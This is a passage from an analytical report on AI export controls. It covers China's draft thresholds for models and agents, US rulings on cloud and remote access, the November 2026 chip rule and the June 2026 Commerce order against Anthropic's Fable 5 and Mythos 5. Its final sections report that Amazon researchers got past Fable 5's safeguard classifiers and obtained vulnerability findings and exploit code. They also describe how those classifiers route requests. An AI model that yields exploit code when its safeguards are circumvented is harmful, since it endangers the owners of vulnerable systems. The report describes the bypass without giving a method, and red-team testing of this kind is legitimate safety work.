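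The rule's fate is therefore weak evidence about whether a limit on weights would work. No company had to obtain a licence under 4E091, and Commerce objected mainly to the wider system for chips and countries. When Commerce issued its order against Anthropic in June 2026, the 10^26 threshold was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China regulates technology exports through a catalogue with two parts. One part lists technologies that nobody may export. The other, which is much longer, lists restricted technologies, which in practice companies must apply for a licence to export. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes both parts in a note to its translation of the Chinese Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*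 (2025).

On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue in *Announcement No. 48* (2026), 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Global Times reported in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that 14 would join the prohibited part and 26 the restricted part.

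The numbers are in an annex, whose contents Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, set out in detail for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. The core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that include its weights
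- its abilities are at a world-leading level, which the draft equates with a place in the top ten

The first two tests depend only on the model, but a model's rank also depends on what competitors release, so the same model could need a licence in March and not in September. That fits the Chinese government's practice of removing technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, but it makes long-term contracts with foreign customers hard to plan.

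Some of the draft's limits depend on a model's training data, not its size or ability. The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of models trained on "important data", two categories in Chinese data-security law. *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), a commentary from a social media account affiliated with state television, says these limits apply to models of any size. A likely reason is that a model can reproduce parts of its training data, so a foreign buyer of the weights might recover some of it.

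Rong identifies three Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The restrictions would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are closed, because the ministries would exclude technology that is already public, including the open versions of the other two. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls below the parameter threshold but meets the ranking test. It would also be exempt, because DeepSeek has published the full weights.

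The draft is slightly less lenient towards open models released in future. Caixin's *China Restricts or Prohibits Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that developers could get automatic licences for them. Developers would still have to file, but the Commerce Ministry says they could essentially export as soon as they had filed.

Under China's draft, a developer that wants to license a closed model to one bank in Singapore would have to apply and might be refused, but approval would be automatic if it published the same weights for everybody. BIS left a similar gap in 4E091 by exempting open weights. The Chinese government may mainly want to stop foreign companies from acquiring valuable technology privately, while encouraging an open-source industry that has made Chinese models popular abroad. That would explain the gap in its draft better than a wish to keep a dangerous ability away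 from foreigners. Rong's description of the listed technologies as "core national assets" supports this reading.

### Agents and offensive cyber tools

The draft also sets numerical limits for agents, systems that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. As Rong reports them, an agent technology would need a licence if it can do any of the following:

- break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 per cent accuracy in dividing the work and 90 per cent success on the subtasks
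- coordinate at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time a single agent would take and with 85 per cent consistency
- choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90 per cent accuracy, and succeed 90 per cent of the time when it combines three or more

Products from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu might qualify, in Rong's view, if those companies transferred the technology abroad or installed it there.

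Another set of limits covers systems that make decisions in real time. To fall under it, a system must do all of the following: either plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least 10 agents, respond within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least 10 units, and beat 90 per cent of humans on a standard game benchmark. Rong points out that these limits, which seem to describe military command software, could also fit the programs that Chinese companies have built to play *Honor of Kings* and *StarCraft II*. A company could still sell the game abroad, but it might need a licence to export the engine that makes the decisions.

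An agent that reaches the high-performance limits would move to the prohibited list if its maker designed it wholly or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Intended use therefore matters as well as performance, as it does in the US exception for cybersecurity tools.

These figures are harder to apply than a machine tool's positioning accuracy, though they look as precise. A 90 per cent success rate means little until someone specifies the tasks, and a developer could raise or lower its agent's score by choosing easier or harder ones. Tools or agents are easier to count, but a developer can reduce their number simply by changing a software setting.

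Two other entries deal with hacking. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) told journalists on the day of the announcement that the government would prohibit exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, but only restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. The ministry feared that terrorists or other hostile groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence systems or government networks.

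The distinction is sensible, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. BIS reached a similar position on intrusion software only after security researchers had objected to its 2015 proposal. But a single general-purpose model may be able to find flaws and write malware. The scope of the control then depends on whether "technology" for generating malicious code means a specialised system or any model with that ability. On the wider reading, the Chinese government could prohibit exports of a leading model because it can write malware, among many other things.

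### Registration and remote use

The numerical limits are a proposal, but on the day the ministries published it, they also imposed a duty to register. Under Announcement No. 48, a company must now register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any of the listed technologies, and must also register exports already under way. It must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its use, and estimate the value of the deal. As in the American system, the company must decide for itself whether its technology is on the list.

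The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology to someone abroad, licenses technology from China for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The Commerce Ministry can also require registration in other cases by giving notice. This power resembles the American is-informed letter, but the Chinese company has to register rather than obtain a licence.

The clause on foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong recounts that Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the purchase in April 2026, and that Manus announced in August that it was independent again. The staff and code of such a company may already be abroad when it is sold, so the sale can change who controls them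 without anyone sending a file. 4E091's threshold would not have caught such a deal because it depended on the model and not on who owned its developer.

DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed their registrations for open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the company's registration concerned the transfer of the underlying technology rather than access to the foreign market.

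China's position on remote services is more explicit than the AI Diffusion Rule's. The Ministry of Commerce said the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, website, app or subscription service is not a technology export. Installing the model on computers abroad is an export, although a company would qualify for an automatic licence if it used its own overseas cloud or another arrangement with relatively manageable risks.

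The ministry also exempted lightweight installations on users' own devices. This fits its principle less well, because a model that runs on a phone in Jakarta has left China in some form. Officials probably think a version small enough for a phone gives away little of value. Companies will need to know how small a "lightweight" model must be, particularly as small models improve.

Public comments closed on 15 November 2026. The numerical limits are not yet in force, because the ministries still have to adopt and publish a revised catalogue. The duty to register lasts until they do.

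### Counting operations

A developer can estimate whether a model passes the 10^26 test with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one, the model multiplies a number by each parameter it uses and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. During training, the computer also works backwards through the model to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. The total of about six leaves out some parts of the calculation, but it is close enough to show whether a model is near the threshold.

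In a dense model, every token uses every parameter. A sparse model sends each token through only a few of its many specialised blocks, so it can have far more parameters without needing proportionately more computing. The examples below show how much this difference matters for the Chinese tests.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Reaches 10^26? | Reaches 2 trillion parameters? |
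|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 400 billion | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Dense | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Sparse | 3 trillion | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | No | Yes |

The sparse model took half as many operations to train as the smaller dense model, though it has more than seven times as many parameters. Its developer would have to train it on about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. The US rule's entry 4E091 would not have covered the model, but China's draft would restrict it.

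The parameter test adds little for dense models. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters reaches the compute threshold after training on only 8.3 trillion tokens, fewer than any model in the table used. The parameter test matters for sparse models, which is probably why the Chinese ministries included it. But a developer can avoid it by building a sparse model with slightly fewer parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is well under the limit and still in the top ten.

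### Does compute still predict ability?

The main objection to compute thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to train better models with less compute. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. In December 2024, the month before BIS issued its rule, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a sparse model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet it did better than Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported.

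The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take an eighth as many two years later. The plausible range is 5 to 14 months per halving, and the estimate is based on models up to 2023. Even at the slow end, the requirement would fall by about 70 per cent in two years.

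DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a more recent Chinese model ranked among the world's ten best, may also be well below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations that both governments chose. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would reach that threshold only if the model used more than 550 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, and sparse models normally use a much smaller share.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation that makes a model capable. A small model can learn from a large one's answers through distillation, but its operation count doesn't include the operations used to train the large one. Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. The formula doesn't count that computing power because the model uses it after training. A regulator can write a rule that counts some of these operations, but that makes the count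 harder to check.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that developers can estimate a model's total training compute months before release, because they must decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before training starts. This gives them time to tighten security, plan where to store the weights, and apply for a licence if they need one. Officials can compare a developer's figure with records of chips and electricity. Tests of dangerous abilities come later, and their results depend on how hard the testers try to bring an ability out. With the same methods and data, more computing also still tends to produce a better model, so a threshold can pick out the models that deserve closer examination.

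That reply is good enough for a first filter, but much weaker for a rule that leaves every model below the compute threshold uncontrolled, as 4E091 did. China's draft partly avoids the problem by adding a ranking test, but control of efficient models then depends mainly on the ranking, with the compute threshold as a backstop. Limits based on measured abilities would address the danger more directly, though they have their own difficulties.

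How a government should update the threshold depends on the control's purpose. If it wants to keep a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, out of the wrong hands, the threshold has to fall over time, because the same ability takes less and less computing power. A lower threshold would also catch a growing number of harmless models. If the government wants to preserve a lead over its rivals, the threshold should rise as the best available models improve. BIS cited both aims, but its exclusion for models weaker than the best open ones could only raise the threshold. The rule had no mechanism to lower it when a smaller training run began to produce a dangerous model.

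## Remote access to computing: a service or an export

The US and Chinese limits on models apply when a developer hands over a copy. But people can also use a computer or a program they don't have, by connecting to a machine that somebody else runs. BIS had to decide how export controls applied to remote access long before anyone sold access to a language model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security answered this question in advisory opinion letters it sent in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In an advisory opinion, the bureau tells a company how it would apply the rules to the facts the company has described. All of the letters appear on the bureau's public list of *Advisory Opinions*.

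### What BIS told the cloud companies

In October 2008, a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security whether renting out computing capacity was subject to the EAR if no controlled software or technology was transferred. Customers would store data or run programs on the company's machines over the internet, and the company could not see what those programs did. The bureau replied in January 2009 that the service was not subject to the EAR, because the regulations control items and the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

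If the provider sent a customer a controlled program for connecting to the system, or an unpublished manual on how to use it, that transfer was still an export.

The company also asked who exports the results when a customer abroad downloads them. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. But the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so the foreign customer couldn't be one either. BIS seems to have accepted that some downloads have no exporter. It added that a provider does not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

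Under a separate rule, however, Americans need a licence for any service that they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS said this rule covered cloud computing even though the service itself was outside the EAR. A company that knowingly rented computers to a foreign nerve-gas laboratory without a licence would therefore break the law.

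The 2011 letter dealt with cloud providers' own staff. Suppose the Ohio milling-machine company stores its blueprints with a provider, and one of the provider's administrators, an Indian citizen working in the United States, can read them. BIS concluded that the provider had not made a deemed export, because it was not an "exporter". Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that the word "deemed" extends the rule to people who are not exporters in the ordinary sense. The objection looks right. The law firm Nixon Peabody, in *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011), noted that the customer was therefore probably responsible. Customers could not shift that responsibility to the provider by contract, and many did not know where their data was.

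The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its reasoning from computing power to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). The opinion concerned online stores whose customers use an application on the provider's server and never download it. Some of the applications were encryption products that many foreign governments could not receive without a licence. BIS concluded that a foreign user who sends data to an American server and gets processed data back has received no software. A foreign ministry could therefore use every feature of a program that it could not lawfully download without a licence. BIS applied the same reasoning to servers abroad, so if a company had lawfully exported the program to a private operator in another country, government customers could use it on that operator's servers without causing a reexport.

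The lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that this letter completed the explanation of how providers could serve foreigners without export licences. The letter also showed how far the legal test had moved from what the user can do. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of Adobe Photoshop, which a foreigner can use on an American server exactly as they would on a home computer.

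BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. In 2014 it wrote that there "may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when. That reservation matters for AI because BIS later classified model weights as technology. Lawyers now cite the letters in the dispute over the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### Chips for rent

The reasoning had its largest effect on AI chips. BIS began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the limits in stages. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips could still rent time on them in Malaysia or California, because the data centre's owner had acquired them lawfully and was only selling a service. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) confirms that until November 2026 US export controls did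 not bar data centres from selling such access. Treasury sanctions can forbid services to listed people and embargoed countries, but the United States has no general embargo on China.

Renting suits AI training particularly well because a company can train a model on rented chips, leave with the weights, and never use those chips again. A manufacturer, by contrast, needs a milling machine for as long as it wants to make parts.

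BIS had tried to limit remote access through conditions on chip sales, including promises that the AI Diffusion Rule would have required from some buyers. A January 2026 licensing rule for exports of certain chips to China required recipients to screen their customers and prevent remote access by unauthorised parties (Federal Register, 2026). That protected against use by listed companies and the military, but it did not stop Chinese developers from renting chips elsewhere.

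### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to treat remote access as a regulated act in its own right, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, or H.R. 2683, would do this by adding a definition to ECRA and then inserting the new term throughout the statute. The definition has six conditions:

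- The user must have access to an item under US export jurisdiction. Items include software and technology, so the bill would cover weights and code as well as chips.
- The user must be "a foreign person". The bill does not name any countries, and a Canadian dentist would count as much as a Chinese chip designer.
- The access must be through a network, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The user must be somewhere other than "where the item is physically located". No border is necessary, so a French student in Boston who uses a server in Oregon would qualify.
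- The access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. The bill would leave the mental state that prosecutors must prove for a crime as it is, so negligence would matter mainly for civil penalties.
- The Secretary of Commerce must determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

The bill's reach depends almost entirely on the Secretary's determination that remote access could pose a serious risk, because millions of foreigners meet the other conditions every day when they log in to American business software. The bill sets no criteria for a serious risk, and "could" is an easy standard to meet. It would also let BIS use is-informed letters for remote access. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy, but it would not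 need the committees' approval.

Some members may have thought they were voting for a narrower bill. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cosponsor Michael Baumgartner said the bill covered access by "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The text the House passed has no such limit.

The Senate's version, S. 3519, is narrower because it covers only cloud infrastructure, which normally means processors, storage and networks that customers rent to run software they choose.

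### Whether the bills would reach a model's API

The House bill could probably cover remote access to a model. A model's weights and code are software or technology, the servers that run them contain controlled chips, and a foreign customer uses all of these over the internet. It would not matter that the customer never gets a copy. The bill's test is the risk from "the use of the item", and sending a prompt is the ordinary way to use a model, so a developer would have a weak case if it argued that its customers have access only to the answers.

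The speeches fit this reading, although most of them were about chips. Bill Huizenga, who chairs a House subcommittee on Asia, wanted to restrict China's "cloud-based access to our most advanced AI technologies". Baumgartner's examples included access to tools for offensive hacking. He also told the House that if the government can prohibit exporting a technology, it should be able to control remote access to it, a principle that applies as easily to a model as to a processor.

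The Senate text probably would not cover API access. A customer who rents a cluster to train a model is using infrastructure, but an API customer doesn't choose the software or control the machine. Oddly, a Chinese company might therefore need a licence to rent American chips and run an open-weight model that anyone can download, but not to send prompts to a stronger American model whose weights are secret. That may satisfy senators who are worried about Chinese companies training their own models, but it makes little sense if the danger is what a finished model can help its users do.

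The Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) needs the Senate's agreement to become law, and Congress has since concentrated on other chip bills. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill would tighten China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it within days. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, names three measures that restrict exports of chips and the machines that make them, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them.

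### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access without waiting for Congress. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments to follow. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a regulation under a statute that Commerce administers. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

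The rule does not make the rental of computing power an export. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if the person doing so knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will judge applications case by case. The data centre in Johor therefore needs permission to receive the chips it uses to serve the customer in Shanghai.

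The 2009 letter offers a precedent for this. Companies could then ship some powerful computers without an individual licence if they kept citizens of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, from using them in person or over a network. BIS said the condition still applied to a computer providing a cloud service. But BIS gave up on enforcing the condition where a cloud spread each customer's work over many machines, because nobody could tell which machine a given person was using. The November rule avoids that difficulty by counting the computing power a customer receives, regardless of which chips supply it.

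The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence, because the change counts as an in-country transfer even if the chips do not move. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The same document removed entry 4E091, which covered model weights.

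### How much computing is significant

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. For most AI chips this measure is the number of operations a chip can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the calculation is:

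12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 760 chips

A Chinese company can therefore rent up to about 760 H100s, or around 330 of the newer, faster B200s, in one data centre before the threshold applies.

The threshold corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need more than four years to perform the 10^26 operations in the AI Diffusion Rule's test for models. In about seven weeks, it could perform the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. Real training runs take two or three times as long, because chips spend much of the time waiting for data. A Chinese developer could still train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on a cluster just under the limit, and better training methods will steadily increase what it can do with the same number of chips.

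Developers might try to divide their work among several data centres, so BIS counts data centres together if they share resources and balance their workloads as one system. This should work fairly well against large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. It works less well against a company running a finished model for customers, because the company can send each request to a different, unconnected site.

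The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a website shows each visitor. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded these systems because, it said, they do not pose the same threat to national security. Chinese retailers and social media companies can therefore keep using American chips to serve their customers abroad. But a recommender is a neural network that runs on the same chips as a language model, and a data centre can't confirm that a tenant is running only a recommender without checking what the tenant does.

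The threshold would rarely affect an API. A Chinese company that sent an enormous number of prompts to a model in an overseas data centre might have "indirect access" to significant computing power, which the rule covers. But the rule depends on how much computing a customer gets, and a model's most dangerous answer may take no more computing than a harmless one. A single user who asks a model to find a way into a power station's network, for example, needs very little.

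The rule also seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, since nobody exports or transfers them abroad. The table shows how each approach would treat four cases, assuming no link to weapons programmes. "Could" means that a licence would be needed only if Commerce used its power to require one.

| Case | BIS opinions alone | November rule | House bill | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
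| A Chinese company rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model | No licence | Licence needed | Could require one | Could require one |
| The same company rents 2,000 H100s in Virginia | No licence | Probably none | Could require one | Could require one |
| The same company sends prompts to a model in Virginia | No licence, on the 2014 reasoning | None | Could require one | Probably none |
| A German student sends one prompt to that model | No licence, on the 2014 reasoning | None | Could require one | Probably none |

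### Is renting a chip like buying one?

Huizenga argued for closing the gap because "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". A control on sales achieves little if the buyer can rent the same computing power elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that customers could use rented computing to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Closing the gap had bipartisan support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved H.R. 2683 by 51 votes to none, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

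One reply is that a cloud provider, like a developer that keeps its model's weights, can still cut off a customer, whereas a seller can't recall a chip from a warehouse in Shenzhen. The strength of this argument depends on what the customer does. If a Chinese bank rents chips to run a model every day, the provider can stop it at any time. But if a developer rents them for three months to train a model, cutting it off after the training is done is useless. This supports a limit on large training clusters more than a limit on remote access in general, but the November rule covers both training and running models.

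Cloud providers object that they cannot see what their customers run, as the company that made the 2008 inquiry also said. The headquarters test partly answers this objection, because a provider can find out who rents hundreds of chips without reading anyone's code, though it must still trace the customer's owners and ask whether the customer resells capacity. But the exclusion for recommender systems depends on what the chips are doing, so it brings the original problem back. A provider will probably have to rely on the customer's word and some monitoring of how the customer uses the chips.

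Trade lawyers are more concerned about how the rule treats past projects. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators could point out that BIS had told the industry in letters since 2009 that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR. BIS could answer that its letters covered the service, not every use an owner might make of its chips. The operators have the stronger argument for the years before the rule, because a company that read the letters had little reason to think that taking on a new tenant could count as transferring its chips. Their argument is much weaker against a requirement that applies from now on.

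Morrison Foerster also advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. Operators with several sites may have to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers from everything else, and would then lose some of the efficiency that makes a cloud cheap. The usual exemption for foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content does not apply.

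The commercial risk is that data centres abroad will buy chips from someone else if American ones come with rules about tenants. Congress noted this weakness of one-country controls in ECRA, but it matters only if comparable chips are widely available. For now they are not, and the EAR also cover many chips made abroad. The rule should remain effective as long as that is true. A Chinese supplier with enough competitive chips to export would quickly weaken it, and data centres that had just lost their Chinese tenants would be likely buyers.

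## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to a single company, Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or releasing either AI model to a foreign person anywhere. Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers that night, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The letter came five months before BIS issued its November rule on chips for overseas data centres.

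### One model in two versions

Anthropic launched the models on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Fable 5 was the version for the general public. When a Fable 5 user asked about some sensitive topics, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened on average in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The switch was triggered by classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for potentially harmful requests and answers. Anthropic made the classifiers block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would often still not reach anything dangerous.

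Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards. Anthropic offered it only through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme by early June. Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with a smaller group in April and warned that its ability to find security flaws made a wider release too risky. Someone who defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards would in effect have Mythos 5, which helps explain why officials took a weakness in the public version so seriously.

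Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites an unnamed person close to the company who went further, saying the government had approved the release.

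### Friday 12 June

On the Thursday evening, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that on a call at 1 pm Washington time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but providing no details.

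The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the complaint in a later lawsuit gives 90 minutes as the time BIS allowed for complying with the order. The Anthropic source's version fits the times better, because a 90-minute deadline starting at 1 pm would have passed almost three hours before the letter came, and the licence requirement took effect immediately.

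### What the letter required

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the is-informed letter and addressed it to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

The main sentence appears in a Bloomberg story reprinted as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before it exported, reexported or transferred the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". Cyber Security News, in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, matches the transactions to sections of the EAR:

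- sending or taking the model abroad by any means
- sending or taking it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person in the United States, which is a deemed export

The letter also covered deemed reexports, in which someone abroad releases technology to a citizen of a third country. Lawyers disagree about whether a reply to a prompt falls into any of these categories.

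Anthropic and most newspapers wrote that the order barred "foreign nationals", but "foreign person" has a narrower meaning for individuals. A French engineer with a green card is a foreign national but not a foreign person, because the EAR treat permanent residents like citizens. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, therefore overstated the restriction by writing that only US citizens were allowed access. The letter was also broader than the newspapers suggested, because it covered any destination abroad. If a reply to a prompt counts as sending the model, an American customer on a business trip to Munich needed a licence too.

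Lutnick cited two legal authorities. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or end user.

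The military-intelligence rule covers named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick used it to require licences for Canada and Britain as well. The Harvard Law Review points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* reports that he also did not mention cybersecurity. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported hacking abilities give the risk some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

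The licence requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal. But an individual licence suits a sale to one buyer, such as that of a milling machine, and it is hard to see how a company could have used one to reopen a service with customers all over the world.

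### Why a bar on foreigners became a bar on everyone

American users in the United States needed no licence, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, says the company cut them off too because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

An AI provider can usually see a customer's e-mail address and the network address of each request, and it has billing details for paying customers. A network address gives a rough location, unless the user hides it by connecting through another country. Providers can use it to keep out most users in a particular country, and Anthropic already prohibited access from China. But a user's location doesn't establish their nationality. The Indian engineer at the Ohio milling-machine company connects from Ohio through her employer's account,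 and her requests look just like those of the American at the next desk. If she has her own account, its billing address is in Ohio too.

Users are even harder to identify when they reach a model through a business customer. A company that uses the API often sends requests from its own servers under a single account, so the provider may see one customer when thousands of people are using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that internal tools and automated agents can pass prompts to a restricted model without anyone logging in to it directly. A foreign contractor might use the model that way without knowing it. Some customers also reached Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services, which put another company between Anthropic and the user.

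Identity documents would have helped, but a foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is also a permanent resident or a refugee, and therefore doesn't count as a foreign person. Exporters make such checks when a few dozen engineers will work on a controlled product, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A check that wrongly passed one foreign user in a thousand would let through 100,000 of every 100 million foreign users.

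These difficulties explain why Anthropic shut everyone out on the first night better than they explain the following two weeks. With some time to prepare, Anthropic could probably have asked a few American businesses to certify which of their staff were not foreign persons. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) allows that shutting everyone out may also have served a political purpose. But a partial service would have reached only a small share of customers, and Anthropic would have risked penalties for each mistake.

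The order also applied to Anthropic's staff. Many of the company's foreign-born workers needed the models for their jobs, Axios reports. Anthropic needed a licence to give access to those on work visas. The licence requirement was close to an ordinary deemed-export case for staff who handled the weights, but for staff who only typed prompts it depended on the same disputed reading as for customers.

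### Two accounts of the trigger

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how much this mattered and whether the company responded properly.

Officials first gave their side anonymously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. An administration official added that other companies' models did not worry the government in the same way because they fell short of Mythos's level.

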